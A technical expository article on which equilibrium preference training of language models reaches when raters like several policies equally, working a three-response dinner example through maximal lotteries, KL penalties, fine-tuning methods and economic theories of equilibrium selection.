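# Which equilibrium training selects when a population prefers many policies equally

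## Preference games and the ways policies can tie

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust it towards responses that people prefer. They use a large set of comparisons, in each of which a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Theorists describe this stage as a game in which two players each submit a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. A player's payoff is the share of raters who prefer its response to the other player's. An equilibrium of this preference game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When raters like several policies equally well, the game can have many equilibria, and the raters' preferences don't determine which one training will reach.

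### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a prompt asks for a quick weeknight dinner and the model can give only three responses: lentil soup (A), a mushroom omelette (B), or crackers with jam (C). Raters split evenly between the soup and the omelette, and 70% prefer either dish to the crackers. Each entry below gives the share of raters who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | A | B | C |
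|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The diagonal entries are 0.5 because a response always ties with itself. Entries that mirror each other across the diagonal add up to 1. If raters may declare a draw, it usually counts as half a vote for each side, as in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of voting theory and model training by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026).

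To find the payoff of a policy π against a policy π′, draw one response from each, look up the entry for that pair, and average over all nine possible pairs:

payoff(π, π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y preferred to y′)

Here the sum collapses. Write c and c′ for the probabilities that the two policies give to the crackers. Then

payoff(π, π′) = 0.5 + 0.2 · (c′ − c)

The probabilities of A and B have dropped out, so a policy that suggests crackers 20% of the time scores 0.46 against one that never does, however often either suggests soup or omelettes. Any policy with c = 0 therefore gets at least 0.5 against every opponent, and any policy with c above 0 loses to every policy with c = 0. The equilibrium set is exactly the mixtures of A and B, including always soup, always omelette, an even split and a 93 to 7 split. These policies all tie with each other and have identical payoffs, although someone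 who asks for a dinner idea every week would quickly notice the difference between them.

### From comparisons to a training target

Machine learning researchers turned to comparisons because good behavior is hard to write down as a formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the approach to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. They note that comparing is easier for people than demonstrating, since a rater can recognize the better dinner without being able to cook it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that comparisons record only one probability for each prompt and pair of responses, the probability that one response beats the other. Each of these probabilities is an entry in the table above. Real prompts have far too many possible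 responses to fill in such a table by hand, so developers train a second model to predict the missing entries.

The equilibrium idea is older than language models. In voting theory it is called maximal lotteries, which Halpern and colleagues credit to Kreweras and, for its systematic development, to Fishburn. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) arrived at the same idea in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, while studying problems such as choosing between rankings of search results. They called it a von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy. They wanted a randomized policy because often no single response beats all the others, whereas von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a randomized winner exists.

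In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed training language models to reach this equilibrium. Their preference model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. In each round of training, the current policy produces one response and an opponent policy produces another. The current policy's reward is the estimated probability that its response is preferred. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting one. They tested it on text summarization, where a large language model acting as judge preferred the Nash-MD policies to the starting model in at least 96% of comparisons.

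### Equal scores and ties

More commonly, developers reduce the comparisons to one reward score per response and then train the policy to earn a high average score. The standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that y beats y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Pukdee and colleagues point out that only differences between scores matter, since adding a constant to every score changes no probability. The model fits the dinner example perfectly. A and B get equal scores, both about 0.85 above C, and every mixture of A and B earns the maximum average score. Equal top scores therefore have the same effect as ties in the game, and the two approaches leave exactly the same set of policies open.

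Policies can also tie when no two responses do. Munos and colleagues describe three equally common types of rater whose combined preferences form a cycle: two thirds prefer y2 to y1, two thirds prefer y1 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y2. A policy that gives each response a third of the time ties with all three. These ties do not create more equilibria. "Always y1" ties with the even mixture but loses to y2, so it is not an equilibrium, and the even mixture is the only one. Giving each response a single score cannot represent a cycle, a limit that *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes in comparing the two approaches. If raters compare every pair equally often, the three scores are equal, and every policy earns the maximum reward.

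Suppose the type that prefers y2 to y1 becomes three percentage points rarer, with the other two types making up the difference. The reward-maximizing policy now always gives y1; if that type had instead become more common, the policy would always give y2. The equilibrium of the game, by contrast, barely moves, to about 35%, 35% and 30%. Equal scores therefore occur in more cases than the ties that give a game several equilibria. Those ties are exceptional, since Halpern and colleagues observe that the equilibrium is unique for a generic table.

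### Indifferent and divided populations

The 0.5 between soup and omelette can come from very different populations. In an indifferent population, no rater prefers either dish, so each effectively flips a coin when made to choose. In a divided population, half the raters are vegans who always choose the soup, and the other half hate lentils and always choose the omelette. Both populations produce the same table, so they have the same payoffs and equilibrium set.

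Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much a table of this kind leaves undetermined. They describe a population on a given pair by its average preference, its persistent disagreement τ (how much raters stably differ from one another) and the share α of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the average. At an even split, every combination with τ + α ≤ 1 fits the data equally well. The extreme cases are raters who all answer at random, raters who split permanently into two camps, and raters who have no preference but had to state one.

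One way to separate these cases is to ask the same person about the same pair twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two raters disagree with each other, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals τ/2. With the vegans and the lentil-haters, the difference is 50 percentage points, because different raters disagree half the time and nobody changes their mind. With coin-flippers, it is zero. Repeating the question still cannot distinguish a rater who wavers from one who has no view, so the form also needs an option to abstain.

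*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that one response can also be better on average when comparisons are nearly tied. Suppose a population values one response more on average. The population is then reduced to one rater in a hundred, its members care a hundred times as much, and the other ninety-nine raters are indifferent. The average value of each response is unchanged, but the preference rates are now within half a percentage point of 50%. Diluting the population further in the same way brings the rates arbitrarily close to 50%. The paper uses this construction to prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons.

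An algorithm whose only input is one anonymous label per comparison receives data with the same distribution from the indifferent population and the divided one, so it has no basis for treating them differently when it selects an equilibrium. But the choice matters more to the divided population. Suppose training ends in collapse, the concentration of probability on one of several equally good responses, and the model always suggests omelettes. The indifferent population loses only variety, while half of the divided population is always offered a dinner they will not eat. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, raise a similar objection to Nash learning as a whole, because it optimizes an average, and a response that some people love and others hate can have the same average as one that nearly everybody finds acceptable. How often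 real raters tie in either way is an empirical question.

### The reference policy and the training methods

Preference training rarely starts from nothing. Developers usually begin with a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, and they keep a frozen copy of it as the reference policy. During training they subtract a penalty for moving away from that copy. The penalty rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

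KL(π, reference) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / reference(y))

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as π puts probability where the reference has little. It can therefore rank policies that have equal payoffs. If a reference suggests soup 60% of the time, the omelette 20% and crackers 20%, always suggesting soup has a divergence of 0.51 and always suggesting the omelette has a divergence of 1.61. The even split between soup and the omelette has a divergence of 0.37, and is the maximum-entropy equilibrium because it spreads probability most evenly. The nearest equilibrium, with a divergence of 0.22, is 75% soup and 25% omelette, which keeps the reference's ratio of three to one.

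The same ratio appears in reward-based training. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is proportional to reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β), a formula that Shirali and colleagues use to derive the second method below. Soup and omelette have equal scores, so the exponential multiplies both by the same factor. At β = 0.5 the optimum is 71.7% soup, 23.9% omelette and 4.4% crackers, which keeps soup and omelette at three to one. A weaker penalty reduces the share of crackers further without changing that ratio.

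Three fine-tuning methods recur in the experiments on this question, and they handle an even split differently. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers a controlled way to compare them, using questions on which two social groups give different majority answers. It varies the proportion p of examples in which the first group's answer supplies the training signal, while keeping the prompts and the number of examples fixed. A tie corresponds to p = 0.5.

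Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers. At p = 0.5, half the examples contain one group's answer and half contain the other's, so the policy that fits them best gives each answer half the time, whatever the model did before.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy to pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Every pair in the experiment contains both groups' answers, and the first group's answer is chosen in a proportion p of the pairs. DPO adjusts how much the policy raises one answer's probability relative to the reference, compared with how much it raises the other's. When each answer wins half the time, the best fit raises both by the same factor. In the dinner example, the ratio between the answers' probabilities is again three to one, whereas SFT would aim for one to one.

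Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model produce several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the experiment, the reward goes to the first group's answer with probability p each time a prompt comes up. At p = 0.5, every mixture of the two answers earns the same average reward. Any single update still pushes the policy towards whichever answer was rewarded, and these pushes cancel on average, but not necessarily within one run. If all the sampled responses are the same, they score the same and the reward produces no push, so a policy that has drifted close to "always soup" is seldom pushed back.

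These are the endpoints of idealized training, in which each probability can move freely and the optimizer reaches its goal. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, and its training stops after a limited number of steps.

### Four candidate answers

The starting model or the reference policy may determine which equilibrium training reaches. If training removes the crackers and rescales the rest, a model that began at three to one will end there. The algorithm may also matter, as the difference between the targets of SFT and DPO suggests. So may the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, because with large updates a few lopsided batches can move the policy far before later batches correct it. Finally, the outcome may depend on chance. Every training run uses a random seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the data, the initial values of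 any new weights and the responses the model samples. If two runs differ only in the seed, and one ends on soup and the other on omelettes, the difference is due to chance. These factors can also interact, since a seed might matter a great deal at a high learning rate and hardly at all at a low one.

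## When a preference game has more than one equilibrium

The starting model, the algorithm or chance can decide between equilibria only if a game has more than one. To find out whether it does, subtract one half from every entry of its preference table. In the dinner example, with soup (A), an omelette (B) and crackers (C), this gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
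| **C** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

These entries are margins, and M(y, y′) is the margin of y over y′. A margin of 0.2 means the row's response wins 70% of comparisons. The table is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses flips the sign of the margin.

A policy π is an equilibrium if no opponent beats it more than half the time. An opponent's payoff is an average over the responses it mixes, so it can exceed 0.5 only if one of those responses would do so alone. It is therefore enough to check, for each single response y, that

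Σ π(y′) · M(y, y′) ≤ 0

where the sum runs over all responses y′. If c is the probability of crackers, the condition for soup is 0.2c ≤ 0, which forces c to be zero. The omelette gives the same condition, and the condition for crackers always holds.

Each condition is linear, so if two policies satisfy it, every mixture of them does too. The equilibrium set is therefore convex, so a game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, as Brandl (2016) notes in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Any two equilibria also tie at exactly 0.5, because each gets at least 0.5 against the other and the two payoffs add up to 1.

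When two responses tie, it can be that only some mixtures of them are equilibria. Suppose soup and omelette still tie and soup still beats crackers 70% of the time, but 60% of raters now prefer crackers to the omelette. An equilibrium still never suggests crackers, but it can suggest the omelette at most two thirds of the time. Above that share, an opponent that always suggests crackers would win more than half of comparisons.

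Brandl proves two facts that help to recognize games with more than one equilibrium. First, if a response that an equilibrium never uses ties with that equilibrium, the game has other equilibria. In the example just given, "always soup" is an equilibrium and the unused omelette ties with it. Second, a unique equilibrium uses an odd number of responses, so if an equilibrium mixes exactly two, the game has others.

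### Conditions for a single equilibrium

Most results on uniqueness come from work on maximal lotteries in voting theory. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) defines these lotteries using a game in which each player's payoff is its share of the vote, which is exactly the preference game. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Brandl, Brandt and Seedig instead define the payoff as the share of voters in favor minus the share against. This payoff is twice the margin above, so the equilibria are the same.

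Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997), in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if every off-diagonal entry is an odd integer. This condition holds when the entries are vote margins and an odd number of raters take a side on every pair. For example, 1,001 votes may split 501 to 500 or 600 to 401, but the margin is always odd. Using vote counts instead of shares only rescales the table, so it doesn't change the equilibria.

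The theorem follows from a step in Brandl's work and a parity argument. If a game has two equilibria, the line through them reaches the edge of the equilibrium set at a policy that ties with every response it uses and at least one it doesn't. Multiplying the policy by the game's table gives zero both when the table is restricted to the responses the policy uses and when the extra response is added, so both restricted tables have determinant zero. One of them has an even number of rows. But a table of even size with zeros on the diagonal and odd integers elsewhere has an odd determinant, which can't be zero, so the game can't have two equilibria.

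The argument also works when pairs have different numbers of judgments, as long as each number is odd. Multiplying the whole table by twice the product of those numbers turns every margin into an odd integer. A dataset with one label for every pair therefore has a single equilibrium, even if the population behind it is completely indifferent. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) relies on this case, in which each comparison counts only as a win or a loss. If the only label comes from one rater choosing between soup and an omelette, the equilibrium is the dish that rater picked.

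Other results show that uniqueness is typical. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig show that the populations with a unique maximal lottery form an open and dense set, so a small enough change to such a population preserves uniqueness, and an arbitrarily small change to any other population can create it. Brandl adds that if the margins come from a continuous probability distribution, the probability of more than one equilibrium is zero.

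*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) assumes for its main results on equilibria that no two different responses tie. Under this assumption, a policy that always gives the same response is an equilibrium only if that response is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative. That policy is then the only equilibrium. If instead three responses beat each other in a cycle and all three beat everything else, the only equilibrium mixes all three. The paper also shows that if a fixed number of raters rank the responses at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of responses grows, so a unique equilibrium is often a mixture.

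A preference game can have more than one equilibrium even when no two responses tie. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. A fourth response wins 60% of comparisons with the first and 45% with each of the others. No two responses tie, but the fourth wins exactly half the time against an even mixture of the other three, since 60, 45 and 45 average 50. The equilibria form a line between that even mixture and a policy that gives the first response about 16% of the time, the second 32%, the third never and the fourth 53%.

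### How several equilibria arise

The simplest cause of multiple equilibria is an exact tie between responses that no other response beats, as with soup and omelette. A tie between two responses that both lose to a unique equilibrium doesn't add any equilibria. A divided population can produce many more. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig observe that when two electorates have completely opposed preferences, every lottery is maximal for the two combined. If half the raters rank soup above omelette above crackers and the other half rank them in reverse, every entry in the preference table is 0.5 and every policy is an equilibrium, including "always crackers".

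Near-duplicate responses are a more systematic cause of multiple equilibria in language models. One soup recipe might say "simmer for 20 minutes" and another "simmer for twenty minutes". Voting theorists call alternatives clones if they compare the same way with every other alternative. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) points out that clones need not tie with each other. If 51% of raters prefer numerals and the recipes are otherwise identical, an equilibrium policy that suggests soup never uses the spelled-out version. If no rater has a preference between the two wordings, the rest of the preference table still determines how often the policy suggests soup, but any split between the wordings is an equilibrium. Whether training should treat such versions as one response is a design choice.

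When some responses beat each other in a cycle, the equilibrium set can contain very different policies. If the fourth response now ties with each of the three above that form a cycle, the equilibria are the even mixture of the three, the policy that always gives the fourth, and every blend of these two. A user who repeats a prompt would see varied answers under the even mixture and the same answer every time if the policy always gives the fourth response, although raters as a whole like both policies equally.

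The number of equilibria also multiplies across prompts, because a policy can choose its response to each prompt separately. With 20 prompts and a two-way tie for the best response to each, 2²⁰ (about a million) equilibria give a single fixed response to each prompt. Policies that randomize between tied responses are also equilibria.

Rescaling the payoffs does not remove these ties. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the payoff is some function of the preference rate instead of the rate itself. Any such function gives equal rates equal payoffs, so the rows for soup and omelette remain identical. The paper also proves that no smooth, learnable function can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target policy.

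### Near-ties

One objection is that multiple equilibria arise only by coincidence. Exact ties have probability zero under any continuous distribution, and *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the margin tables with several maximal lotteries as negligible. Liu and colleagues defend their assumption that there are no ties by arguing that an odd number of raters rules them out and that a more precise comparison can resolve any that occur.

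But a unique equilibrium may be only barely better than the alternatives. If 50.5% of raters prefer soup to the omelette, with crackers still far behind both, "always soup" becomes the only equilibrium. Yet every policy that was an equilibrium when the two dishes tied still loses to any opponent at most 50.5% of the time, and only "always omelette" loses that often.

Developers would need about 78,000 independent judgments of this one pair to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50.5% preference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. A 51% preference would take about 20,000. An odd number of judgments rules out a tie, but in a sample of 1,001, the omelette would still win the majority about 38% of the time, and the sampled table would then have the wrong unique equilibrium, "always omelette".

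Liu and colleagues make the same point with an example that has four responses. The fourth response wins 53% of comparisons with the first, 52% with the second and 51% with the third, so always giving it is the unique equilibrium. But no policy loses more than 54% of comparisons to any opponent, and always giving the third response loses at most 51%.

If the fourth response is removed, the other three form a cycle in which the first beats the second with 51%, the second beats the third with 51%, and the third beats the first with 54%. The equilibrium chooses the second response two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. If the first response's win rate against the second rises from 51% to 52%, the shares of the first, second and third responses become one seventh, four sevenths and two sevenths. In a cycle of three, the shares depend on the ratios between the margins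 over 50%, so an error of one percentage point matters a lot when the margins are this small.

Developers usually train a model to predict preferences, which introduces further errors. Shi and colleagues show that if there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is robust to these errors as long as the model gets the direction of every majority right. A small error is most likely to reverse that direction when preferences are nearly tied. So although exact multiplicity may be rare, finite data can leave developers unable to rule out a large set of policies.

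### What a KL penalty changes

The equilibria so far belong to a game without a penalty for leaving the reference policy. With a penalty of weight β, the first player's payoff becomes

payoff(π, π′) − β · KL(π, reference) + β · KL(π′, reference)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive β. The reason is that the penalty leaves only one best reply to each opponent. Without it, a player facing "always soup" can reply with any mixture of soup and omelette and do equally well. The KL divergence is strictly convex, which means that a mixture of two different policies has a lower penalty than the average of their penalties. Two different replies therefore can't both be best, since mixing them would do better than either. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, give the formula for the best reply, which is proportional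 to

reference(y) · exp(payoff(y, π′)/β)

Suppose the penalized game had two equilibria. They would tie, by the same argument as before, because the penalties cancel when the two payoffs are added. Each would do as well against the other as the other does against itself, so both would be best replies to the same policy. Each policy has only one best reply, so the two equilibria must be the same.

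In the original dinner example, the penalized equilibrium keeps the reference's ratio of soup to omelette, just as penalized reward training does. With the earlier reference of 60% soup, 20% omelette and 20% crackers, the equilibrium at β = 0.1 has 72.5% soup, 24.2% omelette and 3.3% crackers. Swapping the reference's shares of soup and omelette would swap the equilibrium's shares too. The equilibrium is therefore unique only for a given reference, and the preferences do not determine which reference to use. Even as β shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium that the policy approaches depends on the reference.

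The reference can also outweigh a small preference. Suppose 50.5% of raters prefer soup, but the reference gives soup 20%, omelette 60% and crackers 20%. At β = 0.1, the penalized equilibrium has about 25% soup and 72% omelette, although "always soup" is the only equilibrium without the penalty. Soup reaches 90% only when β falls to about 0.0015. A near-tie behaves much like an exact tie whenever its margin is small compared with β.

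Even when the equilibrium is unique, training may not reach it. Munos and colleagues prove that their Nash-MD algorithm converges when each response has its own freely adjustable probability. After T steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). Bringing this bound down to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at β = 0.1 and about 8 million at β = 0.01, though actual convergence may be faster. Zhou and colleagues point out that many of these algorithms require solving a smaller optimization problem at each step. For neural networks, developers can only approximate the solution using a few gradient updates, and the errors accumulate.

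### Different policies and different weights

An equilibrium is a policy, and many settings of a model's weights can produce the same policy. In the simplest model, each response has a score, and exponentiating and normalizing the scores gives the probabilities. Zhou and colleagues note that only the differences between scores matter, as with reward scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same policy as 12, 11 and 10. Large networks have many more such redundancies. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

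Different weights can produce the same policy, even when the equilibrium is unique, and the difference in weights doesn't affect users. Two training runs that end with different weights may therefore have reached the same equilibrium. To check, researchers have to compare the probabilities the models give to responses. They need to include prompts outside the training set, because two models that agree on every training prompt may still differ on others. Win rates alone can't distinguish two equilibria, because any two equilibria tie against each other.

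## Equilibrium selection in economics and what carries over

Economists have several theories about which equilibrium players reach when a game has more than one. They developed most of these theories for coordination games, in which players do better when their choices match. Suppose two friends plan to cook together, and each has to shop for either an ambitious dish or a simple one without knowing what the other is buying. Half the ingredients for the ambitious dish are useless on their own, but half the ingredients for the simple dish still make a meal. Each entry below is the payoff to the friend who chooses the row when the other chooses the column. The numbers are from an example in Bergin and Lipman's *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996).

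| | ambitious | simple |
|---|---|---|
| **ambitious** | 8 | 0 |
| **simple** | 4 | 6 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both friends shop for the ambitious dish and one in which both shop for the simple dish. Both are strict, meaning that a friend who switched alone would be worse off.

### Theories of selection

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two criteria for choosing between such equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff. Here it is the ambitious dinner, which gives each friend 8 instead of 6. Risk dominance accounts for what a player could lose if the other chooses differently. A friend who thinks both choices equally likely expects 4 from the ambitious dish and 5 from the simple one, so the simple dinner is risk-dominant. Shopping for the ambitious dish is the better choice only if the other friend does so with a probability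 above 60%. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflict, as Crawford explains in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991).

Other economists replaced this kind of reasoning with models of repeated play and occasional mistakes. The main ones are in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993). In the version Bergin and Lipman analyze, a population plays the game repeatedly. In each round, each player chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round, but with a small probability ε does the opposite.

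With ten players, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to tip the population from the ambitious equilibrium to the simple one, but tipping it back takes seven. If ε is 1%, the ambitious equilibrium lasts about 500,000 rounds on average and the simple one about 860 billion. The population therefore spends more than 99.9999% of its time at or near the simple equilibrium, and this share approaches 100% as ε shrinks to zero. Economists call such an equilibrium stochastically stable. Mailath and colleagues prove that in a large population playing a symmetric game with two choices and two strict equilibria, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

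This is a prediction about the very long run. A population of 100 players that started at the ambitious equilibrium would need 40 simultaneous mistakes to leave it, which would take more than 10⁵² rounds on average. For any realistic number of rounds, the starting point would decide the outcome.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme arrived at risk dominance in a different way in 1993, using a theory they called global games. Suppose shopping for the ambitious dish also brings a bonus θ, whatever the other friend buys, and each friend observes θ with a small private error. If θ is above 6, the ambitious dish is the better choice whatever the other friend does, and if θ is below −4, the simple dish is. Between these values is a cutoff at which a friend is indifferent. A friend whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, and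 so expects the other to choose either dish with equal probability. The ambitious dish is then worth 4 + θ on average and the simple one 5, so the cutoff is θ = 1. In the original game θ is 0, so if the errors are small enough, both friends choose the simple dish.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995 that players choose better replies more often than worse ones, but do not always choose the best. In the logit version of their model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(λ · payoff). At λ = 0 players choose at random, and at a large λ they almost always choose the best reply. For each λ, an equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that this rule produces when the other player uses the same probabilities. In the dinner game, along the path of equilibria that starts at λ = 0, the probability of choosing the ambitious dish falls from 50% to 40% at λ = 0.2, 6%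 at λ = 0.5 and 0.25% at λ = 1. As λ grows, this path also leads to the simple dinner.

### Coordination experiments

People don't consistently follow either payoff dominance or risk dominance. In Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort level from 1 to 7. According to Crawford's account, each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Students earned $1.30 each if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents each if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. It is a strict equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort level, whichever level that is, and the equilibrium at 7 is payoff-dominant.

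The students' effort choices varied widely in the first round and then fell, and within ten rounds 72% had reached an effort of 1. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 84% immediately chose 7, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round, so the students evidently understood the payoffs. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds.

Group size made a large difference. When the same students played in fixed pairs with the original payoffs, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When their partners changed every round, their choices showed no clear trend. A rough calculation helps explain the effect of group size. Against one partner who is equally likely to choose 7 or 1, an effort of 7 earns 70 cents on average, the same as an effort of 1. If 14 other people each choose that way, all of them choose 7 only about once in 16,000 times. Fixed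 partners also have a reason to choose a high effort now, to encourage the other to do so later.

*Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) reports the games in which the starting point mattered most. Each player's payoff depended on the median effort in a group of nine and on how far the player's own effort was from it. With three minor exceptions, Crawford writes, the groups converged completely within five or ten rounds, and the median of the first round determined where. In one version of the game, every effort level paid the same if the whole group chose it. All the equilibria therefore paid equally, as in a preference game, but a player who strayed from the median still earned less. This penalty kept the group at whatever median the first round happened to produce.

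### Unequal mistake rates

The models of repeated play predict the risk-dominant equilibrium because they assume that mistakes are equally likely whatever the population is currently playing. Bergin and Lipman doubt this assumption when mistakes represent experimentation. Players who already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to try something else, while players who earn 6 might hope for more.

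Suppose the mistake rate is still ε when best replies lead the population to the simple dinner, but only ε² when they lead it to the ambitious one. With ten players and ε at 1%, the population now spends about 98% of its time at the ambitious equilibrium. Bergin and Lipman also consider other powers of ε and find that in large populations the prediction reverses once the exponent exceeds 1.5.

Bergin and Lipman's general theorem covers any process with a finite number of states, where a state might be the number of players who choose each dish. They prove that for any distribution over states that the process could maintain forever without mistakes, some choice of arbitrarily small mistake rates brings long-run behavior as close as desired to that distribution. In most such models, a population at a strict equilibrium stays there unless somebody makes a mistake, so suitable mistake rates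 can select any strict equilibrium.

This works only if the mistake rates shrink at different speeds. If mistakes at the ambitious equilibrium were always a tenth as common as at the simple one, the simple equilibrium would still be selected as ε fell to zero. Leaving the simple equilibrium takes three more mistakes than leaving the ambitious one, and for small enough ε that difference outweighs any constant factor.

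One response is to derive the mistake rates from the players' incentives. *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2002) assumes that avoiding mistakes takes effort, so players are more careful where they would lose more by making one. In the dinner game, a player who makes a mistake loses 6 at the simple equilibrium and 4 at the ambitious one. Mistakes are therefore rarer at the simple equilibrium, which restores the original prediction. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result holds without the assumption about effort, as long as players consider their payoff losses when they choose how often to experiment.

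### Applying the theories to a tied game

In the preference game from the previous sections, payoff dominance can't separate "always soup" from "always omelette", because both have a payoff of 0.5. Risk dominance can't either, because choosing soup when the opponent chooses the omelette doesn't lower a player's payoff. Neither criterion can separate any two equilibria in any preference game, since they always tie with each other.

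Private errors of the kind Carlsson and van Damme studied produce a choice, but not through reasoning about the opponent. If soup wins 50.1% of comparisons with the omelette, it is the better response to either dish, so a player should choose soup whenever it estimates that soup's win rate is above 50%. At an exact tie, only the errors determine the choice. If the errors are independent and symmetric, each player picks soup half the time. If both players rely on the same preference model and it slightly overrates omelettes, both pick omelettes.

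The link between Bergin and Lipman's theorem about mistakes and equilibrium selection depends on strict equilibria, and a tied game has none. A player at "always soup" can switch to the omelette without lowering their payoff, so best replies alone don't keep a population there. The theorem still applies to a finite population once someone specifies what indifferent players do, but its implications depend on that rule.

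If indifferent players keep their previous choice, every split of the population between soup and omelette lasts until someone makes a mistake, and suitable mistake rates can select any split. If they instead choose at random between the two dishes, the population keeps moving between splits. Even without mistakes, it then has a single long-run distribution, centered on an even split, and rare mistakes barely change that distribution.

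Constant factors in the mistake rates also matter here, unlike in a game with strict equilibria. Suppose indifferent players keep their previous choice, but in each round 2% of those choosing soup switch to the omelette by mistake and 1% of those choosing the omelette switch to soup. In the long run two thirds of the population choose the omelette, and this share stays the same however small the rates become, as long as the first is double the second. These mistakes don't lower anyone's payoff, so payoffs give no reason to prefer one ratio of rates to another.

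McKelvey and Palfrey's path ends at an even split between soup and omelette. The two have the same payoff, so they have equal probabilities at every λ, while the probability of crackers goes to zero as λ grows. Shrinking the weight β on a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy gives the same result, with λ = 1/β. The split depends on what counts as a separate response. If the soup recipe can be worded in two equally good ways, these count as two responses in the logit model, and soup ends up with two thirds of the probability.

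### An urn that approaches an equilibrium

A process from voting theory is closer to preference training than these models are, because it updates on one comparison at a time. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandl and Brandt imagine an urn of balls, each labeled with one alternative. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, decides which alternative is better, relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and puts both back. With a small probability r, called the mutation rate, a random ball is given a random label instead.

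Brandl and Brandt prove that if the mutation rate r is small enough, and the urn is large enough for that r, the urn's contents are close to a maximal lottery (an equilibrium of the preference game) in almost every round. The initial contents don't matter in the long run. In one simulation with 900 voters, two thirds preferred one alternative to each of the other two. The urn had 50 balls, a mutation rate of 2% and a nearly even starting mix. From round 177 onwards, at least 45 balls carried the winner's name in all but three rounds. By then only 160 voters had made a comparison.

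The proof compares the urn with an idealized one that has infinitely many balls and so follows a smooth path instead of a random one. For any positive r, this path leads to a single resting point, and the KL divergence between that point and the idealized urn's current contents shrinks along the whole path. When the real urn has many balls, its random fluctuations around the path are small.

When a game has several equilibria, the theorem guarantees only that the urn stays close to the set of them. At the resting point, only the mutations affect the ratio of soup to omelette, because comparisons between the two dishes cancel on average and comparisons with crackers increase both in proportion. If mutations produce every label equally often, the resting point has equal shares of soup and omelette, and the limit as r goes to zero is the even split. Brandl and Brandt note that their results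 also hold if some mutations are more common than others. If mutations write "soup" three times as often as "omelette", the resting point has three times as much soup as omelette. The mutations have the same effect here as the reference policy in penalized training.

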